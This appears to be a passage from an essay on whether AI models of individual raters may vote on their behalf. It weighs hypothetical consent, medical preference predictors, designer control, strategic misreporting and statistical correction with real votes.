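The best-known objection to treating "she would have agreed" as consent is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's reply to the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls had asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own talents, tastes and ambitions. In *The Original Position* (1973), Dworkin replied that even if Rawls was right about the answer, nobody had actually chosen anything, and that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

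Dworkin imagines a poker game in which the players discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One player wants to abandon the hand, but another, who is about to win, refuses. It's no use telling him that he would have agreed to abandon such hands if asked beforehand. The real argument is that abandoning the hand is fair, and his imaginary agreement adds nothing to it. The bread case looks similar. If Ana would pick the shelter because it has waited four weeks, the charity can give that wait as its reason without citing her predicted choice.

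It also matters when a person would have agreed. Suppose that on Monday you would have sold a painting for $100, and on Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. Nobody can make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because you would have accepted that price on Monday.

It also matters why someone would have agreed. A player might have accepted a bad rule because he was eager to join the game. Dworkin thinks the rule would bind him if he had actually agreed, but since nobody asked him, he is lucky and the rule doesn't bind him. Likewise, a company can't justify letting models vote for its paid annotators by arguing that they needed the work and would therefore have signed a form allowing it.

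Dworkin does make an exception. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may give him a transfusion partly because he would consent if he were awake. The man loses nothing by not being asked, because his will already favored the transfusion at the time and in the circumstances of the decision. A predicted vote can resemble this case if the model correctly predicts how Ana would answer now, given today's facts. Using a model that relies on her answers from two years ago is more like holding the painting's owner to Monday's price.

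### What consent is for

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, offers probably the best defence of hypothetical consent. He begins by stating the poker objection more precisely:

1. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would consent to it.
2. She would consent because of her own reasons, such as wanting to live.
3. So the transfusion is permissible because of those reasons, and her hypothetical consent does no work.

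Enoch accepts that the doctor's permission to give the transfusion ultimately rests on the patient's reasons, but he denies that this makes her hypothetical consent irrelevant. He compares it to solubility. Several physical structures can make a material dissolve in water. If any of them would have had the same effect on an organism, then the material's solubility explains the effect better than its particular structure does. Similarly, a patient might want the transfusion because she fears death, loves her family or has a philosophy paper to finish. If the doctor may go ahead in all of these cases, but not when the patient would refuse, then the fact that she would consent explains the permission better than her particular reason does.

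This reply suits voting fairly well, because elections also count votes regardless of the reasons behind them. Ana's vote for the shelter would count just as much if her only reason were that she liked the building. So supporters of predicted votes can answer the objection that the predictions add nothing. They still have to show that a predicted choice can replace a real one, and Enoch thinks this depends on why the real choice mattered.

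Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake: a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids it, and a man who is terrified of needles and wishes he weren't. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the man, but that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling, because her refusal would come from a commitment that is part of who she is. He calls the concern behind this judgment *nonalienation*. Hypothetical consent can satisfy it, since the Christian Scientist still has her commitments while she is unconscious.

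Consent also protects what Enoch calls *sovereignty*, or having the last say. In his example, a daughter who worries about her father's health won't pass him the salt. None of the father's deep commitments are at stake, but whether to salt his dinner is his decision. Telling him what he would decide under other conditions doesn't give him the last say.

Enoch thinks sovereignty is central in politics, and he concludes that attempts to base political authority on hypothetical consent "are hopeless". A dictatorship that happened to respect everyone's deep commitments would still be a dictatorship. In the rent cap case, predictions could therefore help a city avoid a policy that its tenants would find abhorrent, but they couldn't give the tenants a say in the decision.

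Much of Enoch's case rests on intuitions about examples, and he admits he is unsure about several of them. He also grants that sovereignty no longer seems relevant in the same way once a patient is unconscious. A supporter of predicted votes might try to extend this point to a self-driving car with half a second to act, but people can approve or reject the rules for such cars in advance.

Voter models may not serve nonalienation very well either. Pairwise comparisons record what someone picked, not whether she stands by her choice. The man at 412 Food Rescue who distrusted his own case-by-case answers rejected the model that predicted them best. If the charity had chosen that model for its accuracy, it would have represented him by the judgments he identified with least.

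### Deciding for someone who can't

Doctors have long had to act on guesses about what people would want. When a patient can no longer decide for herself, a relative or another surrogate usually decides for her, and in many places the surrogate is supposed to use substituted judgment. In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) divide this standard into the factual question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if she were able to, and the moral claim that the surrogate ought to decide the same way.

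A perfect answer to the factual question wouldn't establish the moral claim. The usual argument for that claim is that acting on the prediction respects the autonomy the patient used to have. Young children have never had that autonomy, so Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that predicting what a child will later prefer can't support substituted judgment, though it may help adults judge what is best for the child.

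Surrogates predict patients' choices only moderately well. Researchers usually test them by giving patients hypothetical scenarios, such as a coma with little hope of recovery, and asking surrogates to predict the patients' answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted the patients' answers correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin. In the studies covered by a later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

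Even these figures can overstate how well surrogates predict patients' choices. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted patients' choices about stroke treatment with 76.5% accuracy. They were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, but 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so always predicting the drug would have been slightly more accurate. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was only 0.18 for this question and lower for the others.

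The evidence is mixed on whether surrogates predict a patient's wishes more accurately when the two have discussed them beforehand. Shalowitz and colleagues found that discussion made no difference across the studies they reviewed, and *I Wish I Knew* (2025) reports that it may only make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. But the dementia review includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

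Some surrogates may assume that the patient would choose as they would. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partners' decisions. Participants expected their partners to decide much as they themselves did, though some couples may really think alike. Other surrogates aren't mainly trying to predict the patient's choice. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences.

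### From population averages to a model of the patient

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a simple alternative to surrogates. Their rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule used no information about the individual, but it was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for surrogates on the same scenarios, which were easier than average.

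In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version called the Patient Preference Predictor. A large survey would measure how treatment preferences vary with age, sex, religion and other characteristics, and the predictor would use the results to estimate a particular patient's preference. They suggested that doctors and families could use the estimate as an aid to discussion, as a default that a surrogate could reject, or as a stronger default that only compelling evidence about the patient's values could override.

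Rid and Wendler later co-authored *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), which proposed further training a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how sure she would be, and how she would like others to decide for her, including how much to involve her family.

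Earp and colleagues haven't yet published a test of this design, but other researchers have built a similar prototype with different machine-learning methods. They include Starke and Jox, who had earlier doubted that the personalised predictor would soon be technically feasible. The prototype was up to 70.6% accurate, according to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026).

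| Source of the prediction | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | 16 studies | about 68% |
| Surrogates | Easier scenarios from those studies | 78.4% |
| Simple population rule | The same easier scenarios | 78.5% |
| Surrogates | Stroke treatment | 76.5% |
| Personalised prototype | Its developers' own test | up to 70.6% |

Only the two results for the easier scenarios can be compared directly. They give little reason to think that knowing a patient personally makes surrogates more accurate than a sensible guess about people in general.

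Earp and colleagues (2026) suggest that models based on interviews could do much better than surrogates, citing the 85% accuracy that Park and colleagues originally reported for their survey predictions. But that figure is normalized, while the 68% for surrogates is raw. In the newer version of Park and colleagues' study, the raw accuracy for interviews was 69.4%. The survey questions were also quite different from the medical choices surrogates were asked to predict, so the results don't show that a model would predict those choices better than a husband or wife would.

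### Whose reasons the prediction uses

Critics of the original predictor argued that it would rely on the wrong kind of reasons. A woman may refuse a feeding tube because of what she saw her mother go through. A computer could correctly predict her refusal because most women of her age and education would refuse, but that is not her reason. Some critics hold that respecting her autonomy means deciding for reasons she would accept as her own.

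Earp and colleagues designed the personalised version partly to meet this objection, since it would learn from the patient's own words and choices. They also think the objection sets too strict a standard. If a surrogate knows from a recent conversation that Grandpa wouldn't want treatment in a long coma, but doesn't know why, hardly anyone would say that following his wish disrespects him. This seems right, but in that case Grandpa said what he wanted, so nobody had to predict it.

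Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, turns this difference into a dilemma. If the patient's records contain evidence of what she would want, her family and doctors should look at it themselves, because training a model on it hides whether a remark was recent, serious or a joke. If the records contain no such evidence, the model fills the gap with patterns from the general population, as the original predictor would, but its prediction looks personal. Marchegiani suggests using AI to find the relevant passages and display them word for word, with their dates and context.

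Earp and colleagues think a model's tendency to fall back on common opinions is a technical problem that better training may solve. This may be difficult, judging by the digital twins whose answers stayed closer to the model's default than to the answers of the people they represented. In their 2026 paper, they add that a model could give reasons for its predictions. They imagine one citing a 1990 email in which a man said he would never want to live in a condition like that of his friend's father. But the email is the useful part of that output, and Marchegiani's system would also find it.

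Her dilemma is weaker for voter models. None of Ana's hundred comparisons is about today's bread, and a dispatcher wouldn't learn much from reading them one by one. Together, though, they show how she trades distance against waiting time, and a fitted model can apply that pattern to a new mix of the same facts. People can't easily use this personal evidence without a model. The dilemma returns for questions about the pantry's identity checks, which Ana's record doesn't cover.

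### Evidence of a wish and an act of will

An accurate prediction based on the right reasons would still not be a decision by the patient. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, draw on Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that a patient who writes down her wishes for future treatment in an advance directive exercises her right to decide, as well as giving strong evidence of her preferences, much as someone who signs a will does more than reveal whom she likes. Funer and Hempeler therefore rank a patient's expressed wishes first as grounds for a decision, then her presumed preferences, then her best interests. Even a highly accurate predictor helps only with her presumed preferences.

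Earp and colleagues largely accept this ranking, but they reply that in practice most patients leave no directive, and decades of campaigns have done little to change that. They cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead influenced end-of-life treatment decisions. Funer and Hempeler acknowledge the poor record but think it calls for better planning tools, not just better predictions. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion to combine the two by using the model to draft a directive that the patient could correct and approve while she was still able to. She would then have made a decision, although the draft might sway her.

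*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German anaesthesiologists and internists, found a wide range of attitudes to predicting patients' preferences with AI. It suggests that prediction will seem pointless to doctors who understand autonomy as sovereignty, because it doesn't help the patient weigh the options or decide. For doctors who understand autonomy as authenticity, meaning that treatment fits the patient's own preferences, a better prediction is an improvement. This is close to Enoch's distinction. The paper adds that a doctor who rejects predictions because they don't serve sovereignty should find surrogates equally pointless.

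That is a fair reply in medicine, where the alternative is often a surrogate's guess. It doesn't do much to support predicted votes, because Ana could exercise her right to decide by casting her own vote.

### People who don't want to be predicted

Some people object to how a prediction is made even if they would like the result. The philosopher Jakob Mainz discusses these higher-order preferences about how others find out what we want. A patient may not want doctors to infer her wishes from her religion, or from jokes she posted ten years ago. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini et al., 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% said they would want a predictor to help with decisions about them after a car accident, and 15.2% said they would not.

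Surrogates want some control as well. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but many of those interviewed thought surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. Some also worried that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. The five who rejected predictors said they decided according to the patient's best interests and wouldn't use one.

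Earp and colleagues answer the higher-order objection by making the predictor voluntary. People could refuse it, exclude some kinds of data or say how much weight it should have relative to the family's opinion. But a patient who never heard of the predictor can't have refused it. In 2024 they listed several options for such patients, including asking a surrogate for permission, using only public information and going ahead without permission, but declined to choose between them. In 2026 they took the stricter position that any early use should require explicit consent for each type of data, from the patient or someone entitled to consent for her.

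Predicting whether a patient would object to predictions doesn't solve the problem, because she may object to that prediction too. Majority support doesn't solve it either. If a charity took the survey's 78.9% support as permission to model all its raters, and those raters felt about voting as the people surveyed felt about medicine, it would represent about 15 in every 100 against their will.

### Raters can answer for themselves

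Doctors predict what a patient would choose when the patient can't tell them, but raters can usually answer for themselves. Asking the 23 participants at 412 Food Rescue to vote on every donation would have taken about 40,000 ballots, while asking whether their models could vote for them would have taken 23 questions. The impracticality of asking may therefore justify predicting a participant's view of a particular donation, but not whether that participant would agree to be represented by a model.

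Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. You could predict his answer perfectly and still wrong him by taking the book. Walker (2020) argues in *Value of choice* that accounts of patient choice focus too much on the act of choosing, and that having the opportunity to choose sometimes matters. Ana might happily leave every vote to her model, but she would have had the chance to refuse.

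A patient's decision also mainly concerns her own body, and she has a special authority over it that Ana doesn't have over the bread. Substituted judgment preserves a right the patient had before she fell ill, whereas Ana has a say in the charity's decisions only because the charity gave her one. Ana can let a model vote for her, but she can't consent on behalf of the families who will go without bread if the model is wrong. Those families need a separate reason to accept the procedure, even if every rater has agreed to it.

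This difference partly favours predicted votes. A wrong prediction could kill a patient, while a wrong vote about bread does Ana almost no harm. Her agreement to a clear question when she joins may therefore be enough, without the careful counselling that a good advance directive requires.

The two cases also differ in what happens without a prediction. Someone has to decide how to treat the patient, and withholding treatment is also a decision. A predictor only has to improve on a distressed relative, who judges the patient's wishes correctly about two times in three. If Ana doesn't answer, the charity can count the raters who did, or let a dispatcher choose. Leaving her out can skew the result if the busiest people have distinctive views. But the charity can look for those people and ask them, and until it does, use their predicted views as advice.

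Some raters can't be asked because they have died or answered anonymously on a website. They are the closest to the unconscious patient, but they resemble the patient only partly, because nothing about their own lives depends on the decision. A charity that omits their votes doesn't leave them without care.

### What a rater would have to agree to

Real authorisation requires at least that Ana knows what the model will do. Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, denies that ignorance makes a person's decisions less autonomous. Even if he is right, Ana's consent covers only what she agreed to. If she freely agreed to compare food recipients for a research project, her agreement may be fully autonomous, but it doesn't authorise a model to vote for her.

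The permission also needs a scope. Earp and colleagues would let patients choose which data the model may use and how much weight its output should have, and these choices carry over fairly directly to voting. Ana would also need to know which decisions her permission covers and whether the votes are binding or advisory. She might allow votes on new mixes of distance, poverty and waiting time but want the charity to contact her when a new moral question comes up. She should also know whether the model is meant to predict the answer she would actually give. Earp and colleagues want the medical predictor to reflect a patient's deeper values, so that a fear of needles doesn't determine her treatment. In a vote, the same policy would let a designer discard an answer Ana would actually give because it seemed out of character.

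Because people's answers drift, permission to use their models should expire. It could last a year, or until the charity's work changes in a way the original questions didn't cover. In Dworkin's example, it would be unfair to make someone sell a painting at the price they would have accepted before learning its value. It would likewise be unfair for a charity to keep using Ana's old model after she has learned more about the pantry and would no longer accept the choices it predicts.

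Finally, she must be able to withdraw. Stopping her model from voting is easy, and nothing she has agreed to should make it hard. Removing her influence is harder if other people's models have learned from her answers. The charity should explain this before she agrees, since she may care more about her data than about the vote.

Agreeing to label data doesn't by itself authorise a model to vote on the rater's behalf. It permits the use of her labels for the agreed purpose, which may include training a system. Terms that let a company use her answers for "any purpose" might also cover fitting a model of her, at least legally. But telling the public that she voted for a rule means claiming that she took part in making it, and terms that don't mention voting are poor evidence that she agreed to that. The visitors to the Moral Machine and the annotators in the jury study had even less reason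 to expect their answers to be used this way. The participants at 412 Food Rescue came closest to authorising their models, but even they hadn't agreed to automatic, binding decisions.

A project that starts now can avoid most of these problems by asking people when they join whether a model trained on their answers may vote for them on food donations for the next year, if they can stop it at any time. People who say no can still do the comparisons, and the charity can treat their answers as evidence or invite them to vote themselves. It shouldn't quietly drop them from the count, because people who refuse to let a model represent them may well disagree with the others on other questions too.

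## Who controls the models and how they can be checked

If Ana gives that permission, the charity still decides how to build the model, what software to run it on and when to update it. Any of these decisions can change where the bread goes, even if Ana, Ben and Chloe haven't changed their minds.

### Different results from the same raters

In the original count, the shelter beat the pantry by two votes to one. Each of these changes would reverse that:

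| What the charity changes | Predicted votes for the shelter |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 of 3 |
| It also models two volunteers who share Ben's weights | 2 of 5 |
| It takes waiting time off the list of features | 0 of 3 |
| It moves to a language model that lowers every sum by 0.6 | 1 of 3 |

Without waiting time, the models can use only distance, which all three raters dislike. In the last row, Chloe's sum falls from 0.5 to −0.1, which moves her vote to the pantry. Someone could make all of these changes without bad intentions, because volunteers do the driving, the waiting-time records may be full of mistakes, and the new language model may cost less.

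Language models lean in different directions. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares people's survey answers with simulated ones. On whether immigrants make a country a better place, Gemini's simulated answers were 0.27 standard deviations less favourable than the human answers, while GPT-5-mini's were 0.73 more favourable. Checking one language model against the other wouldn't reliably expose such errors, because both exaggerated support for reducing income differences by almost the same amount (0.48 and 0.47).

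Prompts and settings also affect the results. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological questionnaires in 252 ways, varying the language model, its randomness, the personal details in the prompt and how the questions were presented. The real scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26, while the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The most accurate set-up gave 0.24, but the correlation fell to 0.00 when its randomness setting was lowered from 1 to 0.5, and to −0.18 when the setting was raised to 1.5. When Cummins reworked a well-known published simulation in 66 ways, its agreement with the human data ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

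These simulations used people's demographics, so voter models fitted to a person's own answers might vary less. The human sample was also small. When Cummins split it in half, the halves typically differed from each other about as much as a simulation differed from one of them. But the error in a small human sample is random, whereas a designer can try several set-ups and keep the one whose result she likes.

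Even an honest designer has to choose between matching each person's answers and reproducing the overall distribution of answers. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that prompt changes that improve individual matches can make the overall distribution less realistic. How a person's record is arranged may also matter, as well as how long it is. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) points out that summarising interviews barely reduced accuracy in one project, while summaries of questionnaire answers did worse than the full record in another.

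A set-up that works today may not work next month, because companies can change a language model without announcing it. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that these changes don't all go in one direction. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* advises researchers not to assume that a test still holds later, even if the model's name is the same. The charity's own updates create a similar problem, because it can determine whether the raters' latest answers count in a disputed decision by refitting the models before or after it. Refitting on a fixed timetable would remove that choice.

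The designer also picks the aggregation rule. Fioravanti and colleagues consider a modest requirement that if a rule selects one option, it should also select any option that a majority ranks above that one. Seven established rules, including Kemeny's and Dodgson's, can fail this requirement if people's rankings follow no particular pattern. A designer who wants a certain result may therefore find an established rule that produces it.

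A charity can limit its own discretion by publishing the whole set-up before using it to make decisions. It can also rerun a few hundred past decisions under other reasonable set-ups and report how many come out differently. The designers' choices hardly matter if one decision in fifty changes, but if one in four does, the designers are making many of the decisions themselves.

### Credit for other people's decisions

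Coyne calls it "misattribution" when the public account of what raters do doesn't match how the system works. In the most worrying cases, a company advertises that its raters supplied evidence or held authority but keeps much of the control itself. Responsibility for any harm then seems to pass partly to the raters, although the designers retain most of it. Coyne suggests calling this "responsibility laundering".

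The charity would be extending the director's judgment if it dropped voter models that often disagreed with her, or tested the models against the answers she thinks are correct, and then announced that the community had decided. Coyne considers such control inconsistent with giving raters authority, because selecting people for agreement and overriding them when they differ destroys the independence their authority depends on. The right test of a voter model is whether it matches its own rater, even when everyone else finds that rater unreasonable.

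Coyne argues that raters can have real authority even though designers always make some choices, because designers can in principle keep their distance, as governments do after setting up independent agencies. This seems right, but keeping a distance is harder with voter models. An agency's staff can protest if a minister interferes, whereas nobody may notice when an engineer edits a prompt. In jury learning, the operator's choice of jurors can change the verdict, so presenting the verdict as the jurors' alone would be misleading.

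Coyne also sees an advantage in leaving responsibility with the developers, because someone is then accountable for the harm. The charity could get this advantage by describing its part accurately, for example by saying "We modelled 23 people, chose these seven facts about each recipient and decided to follow the count." A pantry that lost out would then know whom to complain to, which it wouldn't if the charity said only "The community decided."

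### Why people might mislead their own models

Raters control something as well, namely what they tell their models. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, use game theory to study how much two people would choose to reveal. Each person's view is a number *θ*, and the model starts from a default *μ*, its guess about people in general. In the simplest version, if a person reveals a share *r* of the relevant information, her model's expected answer is

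$$r\theta+(1-r)\mu$$

The group's decision is the average of the two models' answers. Each person wants it to be close to her own view, but revealing information takes effort and costs privacy. Her total loss is

$$L=(\theta-\text{decision})^2-\ln(1-r)$$

The last term is the loss from revealing information. It is zero if she reveals nothing and grows without limit as she approaches full disclosure.

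Suppose Ana and Chloe both hold views 0.9 above the default. If neither reveals anything, the default stands and each has a loss of 0.81. If Ana alone reveals a small share *r*, the squared distance falls by about 0.81*r*, but the effort adds about *r*, so her total loss rises. The same is true for Chloe, so both reveal nothing and the default stands, even though they share a different view. If each revealed about a fifth, their losses would fall to about 0.74, but each could reduce her own loss further by leaving the effort to the other. If voting in person took each of them less than 0.81 in effort, both would be better off without the models.

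Under the same formulas, people reveal more when they disagree. Two people whose views are both 3 above the default each reveal two-thirds of their information. If one is 3 above and the other 3 below, each reveals eight-ninths, because staying silent would let the other move the decision away from their view. So a charity whose raters mostly agree with one another can't assume that they have told their models much.

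Chen and colleagues model people who withhold information but not people who lie, and averaging also rewards exaggeration. Suppose Ana thinks a recipient's poverty should earn up to 6 points out of 10, Ben thinks 4, and the charity averages their models' answers. If both report their views honestly, the average is 5. If Ana tells her model 8 instead, the average rises to 6, which is what she wants. Ben can respond by saying 0 and Ana by saying 10, which returns the average to 5 but leaves both models with more extreme views than Ana and Ben hold. Ana might exaggerate even without an opponent. If her model moves only halfway from a default of 4 to whatever she says, she has to say 8 to get an answer of 6.

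The temptation to misreport depends on the procedure. In a single majority vote between two options, Ana gains nothing if her model votes against her real view. *The Alignment Game* (2025) studies a process in which two parties' reported preferences shape a model's output over many rounds, and proves that neither can gain by misreporting, whatever the other reports. Designers can look for procedures with this property, but proving that one procedure has it doesn't show that another does.

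### Handing uncertain questions back

One way to reduce mistakes is to let a model vote only when it is confident and ask the person otherwise. Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, tried this with 88 paid survey takers in the US. The participants answered 25 questions about themselves and three short surveys on subjects such as immigration, crime and health costs. GPT-4o then acted as each person's digital twin and predicted answers to 43 more questions from the same sources. The system filled in an answer if GPT-4o gave it a probability above 75%, and otherwise asked the person. For comparison, participants also answered the questions that the twins had filled in.

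| Questions | Share of the total | Average error on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Answered by the twin | 51.1% | 0.97 |
| Handed back to the person | 48.9% | 1.47 |
| All | 100% | 1.22 |

The twins' confidence helped separate better predictions from worse ones, and the system would have saved people about half the work. But an average error of nearly one point is large for answers the twins gave with 89% confidence on average. Chan and colleagues chose the 75% threshold because it worked well in practice, which may make the result look slightly better than it should. They also didn't report how accurate the twins would have been if they had given everyone the same answers. Only 5.7% of the participants fully trusted the system, and 42% wanted to monitor its decisions.

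Handing questions back to people can also change who votes. At a threshold of 75%, only Ben's model votes on the bread, because it gives the pantry 93%. The charity has to ask Ana and Chloe, whose models favor the shelter at 73% and 62%. If neither replies in time, the pantry wins by one vote to none. At a threshold of 60%, all three models vote and the shelter wins. So the most predictable people gain influence when the others are too busy to reply, and whoever sets the threshold may decide the result.

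This check can't detect mistakes the model makes with high confidence. If the model assigns a 95% probability to Ana disliking identity checks, she won't be asked, even if she favours them. Language models seem prone to such mistakes. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* cites a comparison in which people chose "not sure" 16% of the time when it was available, and simulated respondents only 4%. The charity should therefore ask raters directly whenever a question depends on something they have never judged, however high the model's confidence.

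### Correcting the count with real votes

Asking a random sample of people exposes confident mistakes, because it compares the predictions with real votes. Statisticians can then use the difference to correct the whole count. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a method that needs no assumptions about how the model works. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added an adjustable weight, *λ*, for the predictions. To estimate a share of the vote, the formula is

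$$\text{estimate}=\lambda\cdot\operatorname{mean}_{\text{everyone}}(f)+\operatorname{mean}_{\text{sample}}(Y-\lambda f)$$

*f* is 1 if a person's model predicts a vote for option A and 0 if it doesn't, and *Y* is 1 if the person really votes for A and 0 if they don't. Strictly, "everyone" means the people outside the sample, but this makes little difference in a large electorate. Setting *λ* to 0 ignores the predictions, and setting it to 1 gives the original method.

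In a city with the uneven errors described earlier, 60% of voters support A but the models predict only 44%. The city asks 200 people at random. Suppose 62% of them vote for A, and the models had predicted 48% for them. That is higher than the models' 44% for the whole city, so the sample seems to contain slightly too many people who look like A's supporters, and the formula corrects the 62% downwards. With *λ* = 1, the estimate is 44 + 62 − 48 = 58%. With *λ* = 0.39, it is 62 + 0.39 × (44 − 48), or about 60.4%. A correctly wins either way, whereas the uncorrected count of the models' votes would give the decision to B.

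The correct share is the average result for any fixed *λ*, but some values give steadier estimates than others. For an average or a share, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic show that the best choice is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

where *n* is the number of people asked and *N* the number not asked. In this example, the covariance is 0.096 and the variance is 0.246, so *λ*\* is about 0.39 when *N* is very large. The table gives the typical error of each estimate and the number of real votes that would be equally precise without any models.

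| Method, with 200 people asked | Standard error | Equivalent number of real votes |
|---|---|---|
| Real votes only (*λ* = 0) | 3.5 points | 200 |
| Predictions at full weight (*λ* = 1) | 3.8 points | 163 |
| Predictions at the best weight (*λ* = 0.39) | 3.2 points | 237 |

At full weight, these weak models make the estimate worse than leaving them out, and at the best weight they help only about as much as asking 37 more people. If the models were right 90% of the time about both sides, the best weight would reduce the standard error to 2.1 points, about the same as with 540 real votes. A city with weak models might reasonably drop them and let the 200 people decide. A randomly chosen group whose members really vote is also closer to Coyne's "mini-legislature".

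Current models may often be fairly weak. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 12 studies rebuilt from the Twin-2K-500 data. The twins could reproduce average results but gave little information about which people differed from the average, and the correction needs that information. Newer models and fuller records didn't reliably reduce the number of people researchers had to ask. Researchers also have to estimate the best *λ* from the sample, and small samples often produced no stable gain.

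Designers with many predictions may ask too few people for real votes. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that treating predictions as real answers makes a study look more powerful than it is. In the uneven case, a standard error of 2 points requires about 600 real votes without the models and about 507 with them, even if the city has a million predictions.

The correction changes the total but not Ana's own predicted vote, even if that prediction is wrong. The sample also provides little information about small groups, since a group that makes up 2% of the city would have about four members in it. The method assumes that the people who answer resemble everybody else, so it fails if angry people reply and contented ones don't. A correction for one question may not hold for another. Wang and colleagues treat its stability across populations as something to test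 separately, and a city should draw a new sample when it changes the language model or asks about a new subject.

A charity with 23 raters can't ask 200, but it can ask one randomly chosen rater about each donation. At a dozen donations a day, each rater would get about one question every two days, and the charity would have 200 real votes in less than three weeks. Those votes would show how the models perform on the cases that actually arise, though not whether a particular decision was right.

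### Showing people the votes cast in their names

Ana is the best judge of whether her own predicted vote is wrong, so the charity should show it to her and let her change it. But this only works if she looks at the prediction and notices the mistake, and few of Habermolt's users seemed to look at theirs.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives reason to doubt that people notice when a choice they didn't make is attributed to them. Fifty participants read pairs of chatbot replies, chose the better one and explained their choices. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation showed the reply they had rejected and said they had selected it. Participants detected 9% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Many wrote reasons that fitted the reply they had rejected. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy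 of the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet.

People would probably be better at noticing reversals in votes they cared about. Wu's participants judged unfamiliar text with nothing at stake, and couldn't see the two replies side by side. In earlier research Wu cites on moral and political attitudes, people noticed a third to a half of the reversals. Ana would also know that a model had cast the vote, while Wu's participants were told they had made the choice themselves.

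Even so, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the models are right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 predicted votes are wrong and raters complain about nine of them. The other 91 wrong votes would stand, and a charity that relied on complaints would think its models were about 99% accurate when they were 90% accurate. The charity could estimate how many errors raters miss by showing them a few votes it had deliberately reversed, provided they had agreed to this beforehand and the reversed votes weren't counted. If raters caught one in ten of these, the charity could estimate the number of wrong votes by multiplying the number of complaints by about ten.

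Ana shouldn't have to prove that her model was wrong. If the vote is supposed to be hers, her word should be enough to change it, even if her model has predicted her last fifty answers correctly. The charity should also stop accepting changes before it announces the result. Otherwise only people on the losing side would have a reason to check their votes carefully.

Raters who see only their own votes can't detect some problems. When the charity moved to the language model that lowered every sum by 0.6, the bread went to the pantry because Chloe's vote changed, while Ana's stayed with the shelter and Ben's with the pantry. Chloe's model's probability for the shelter had fallen from 62% to 48%, but she might well accept either answer, so she would have no reason to suspect the new language model. The charity should therefore give its record of changes, and the power to rerun old decisions,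 to somebody who didn't build the models.
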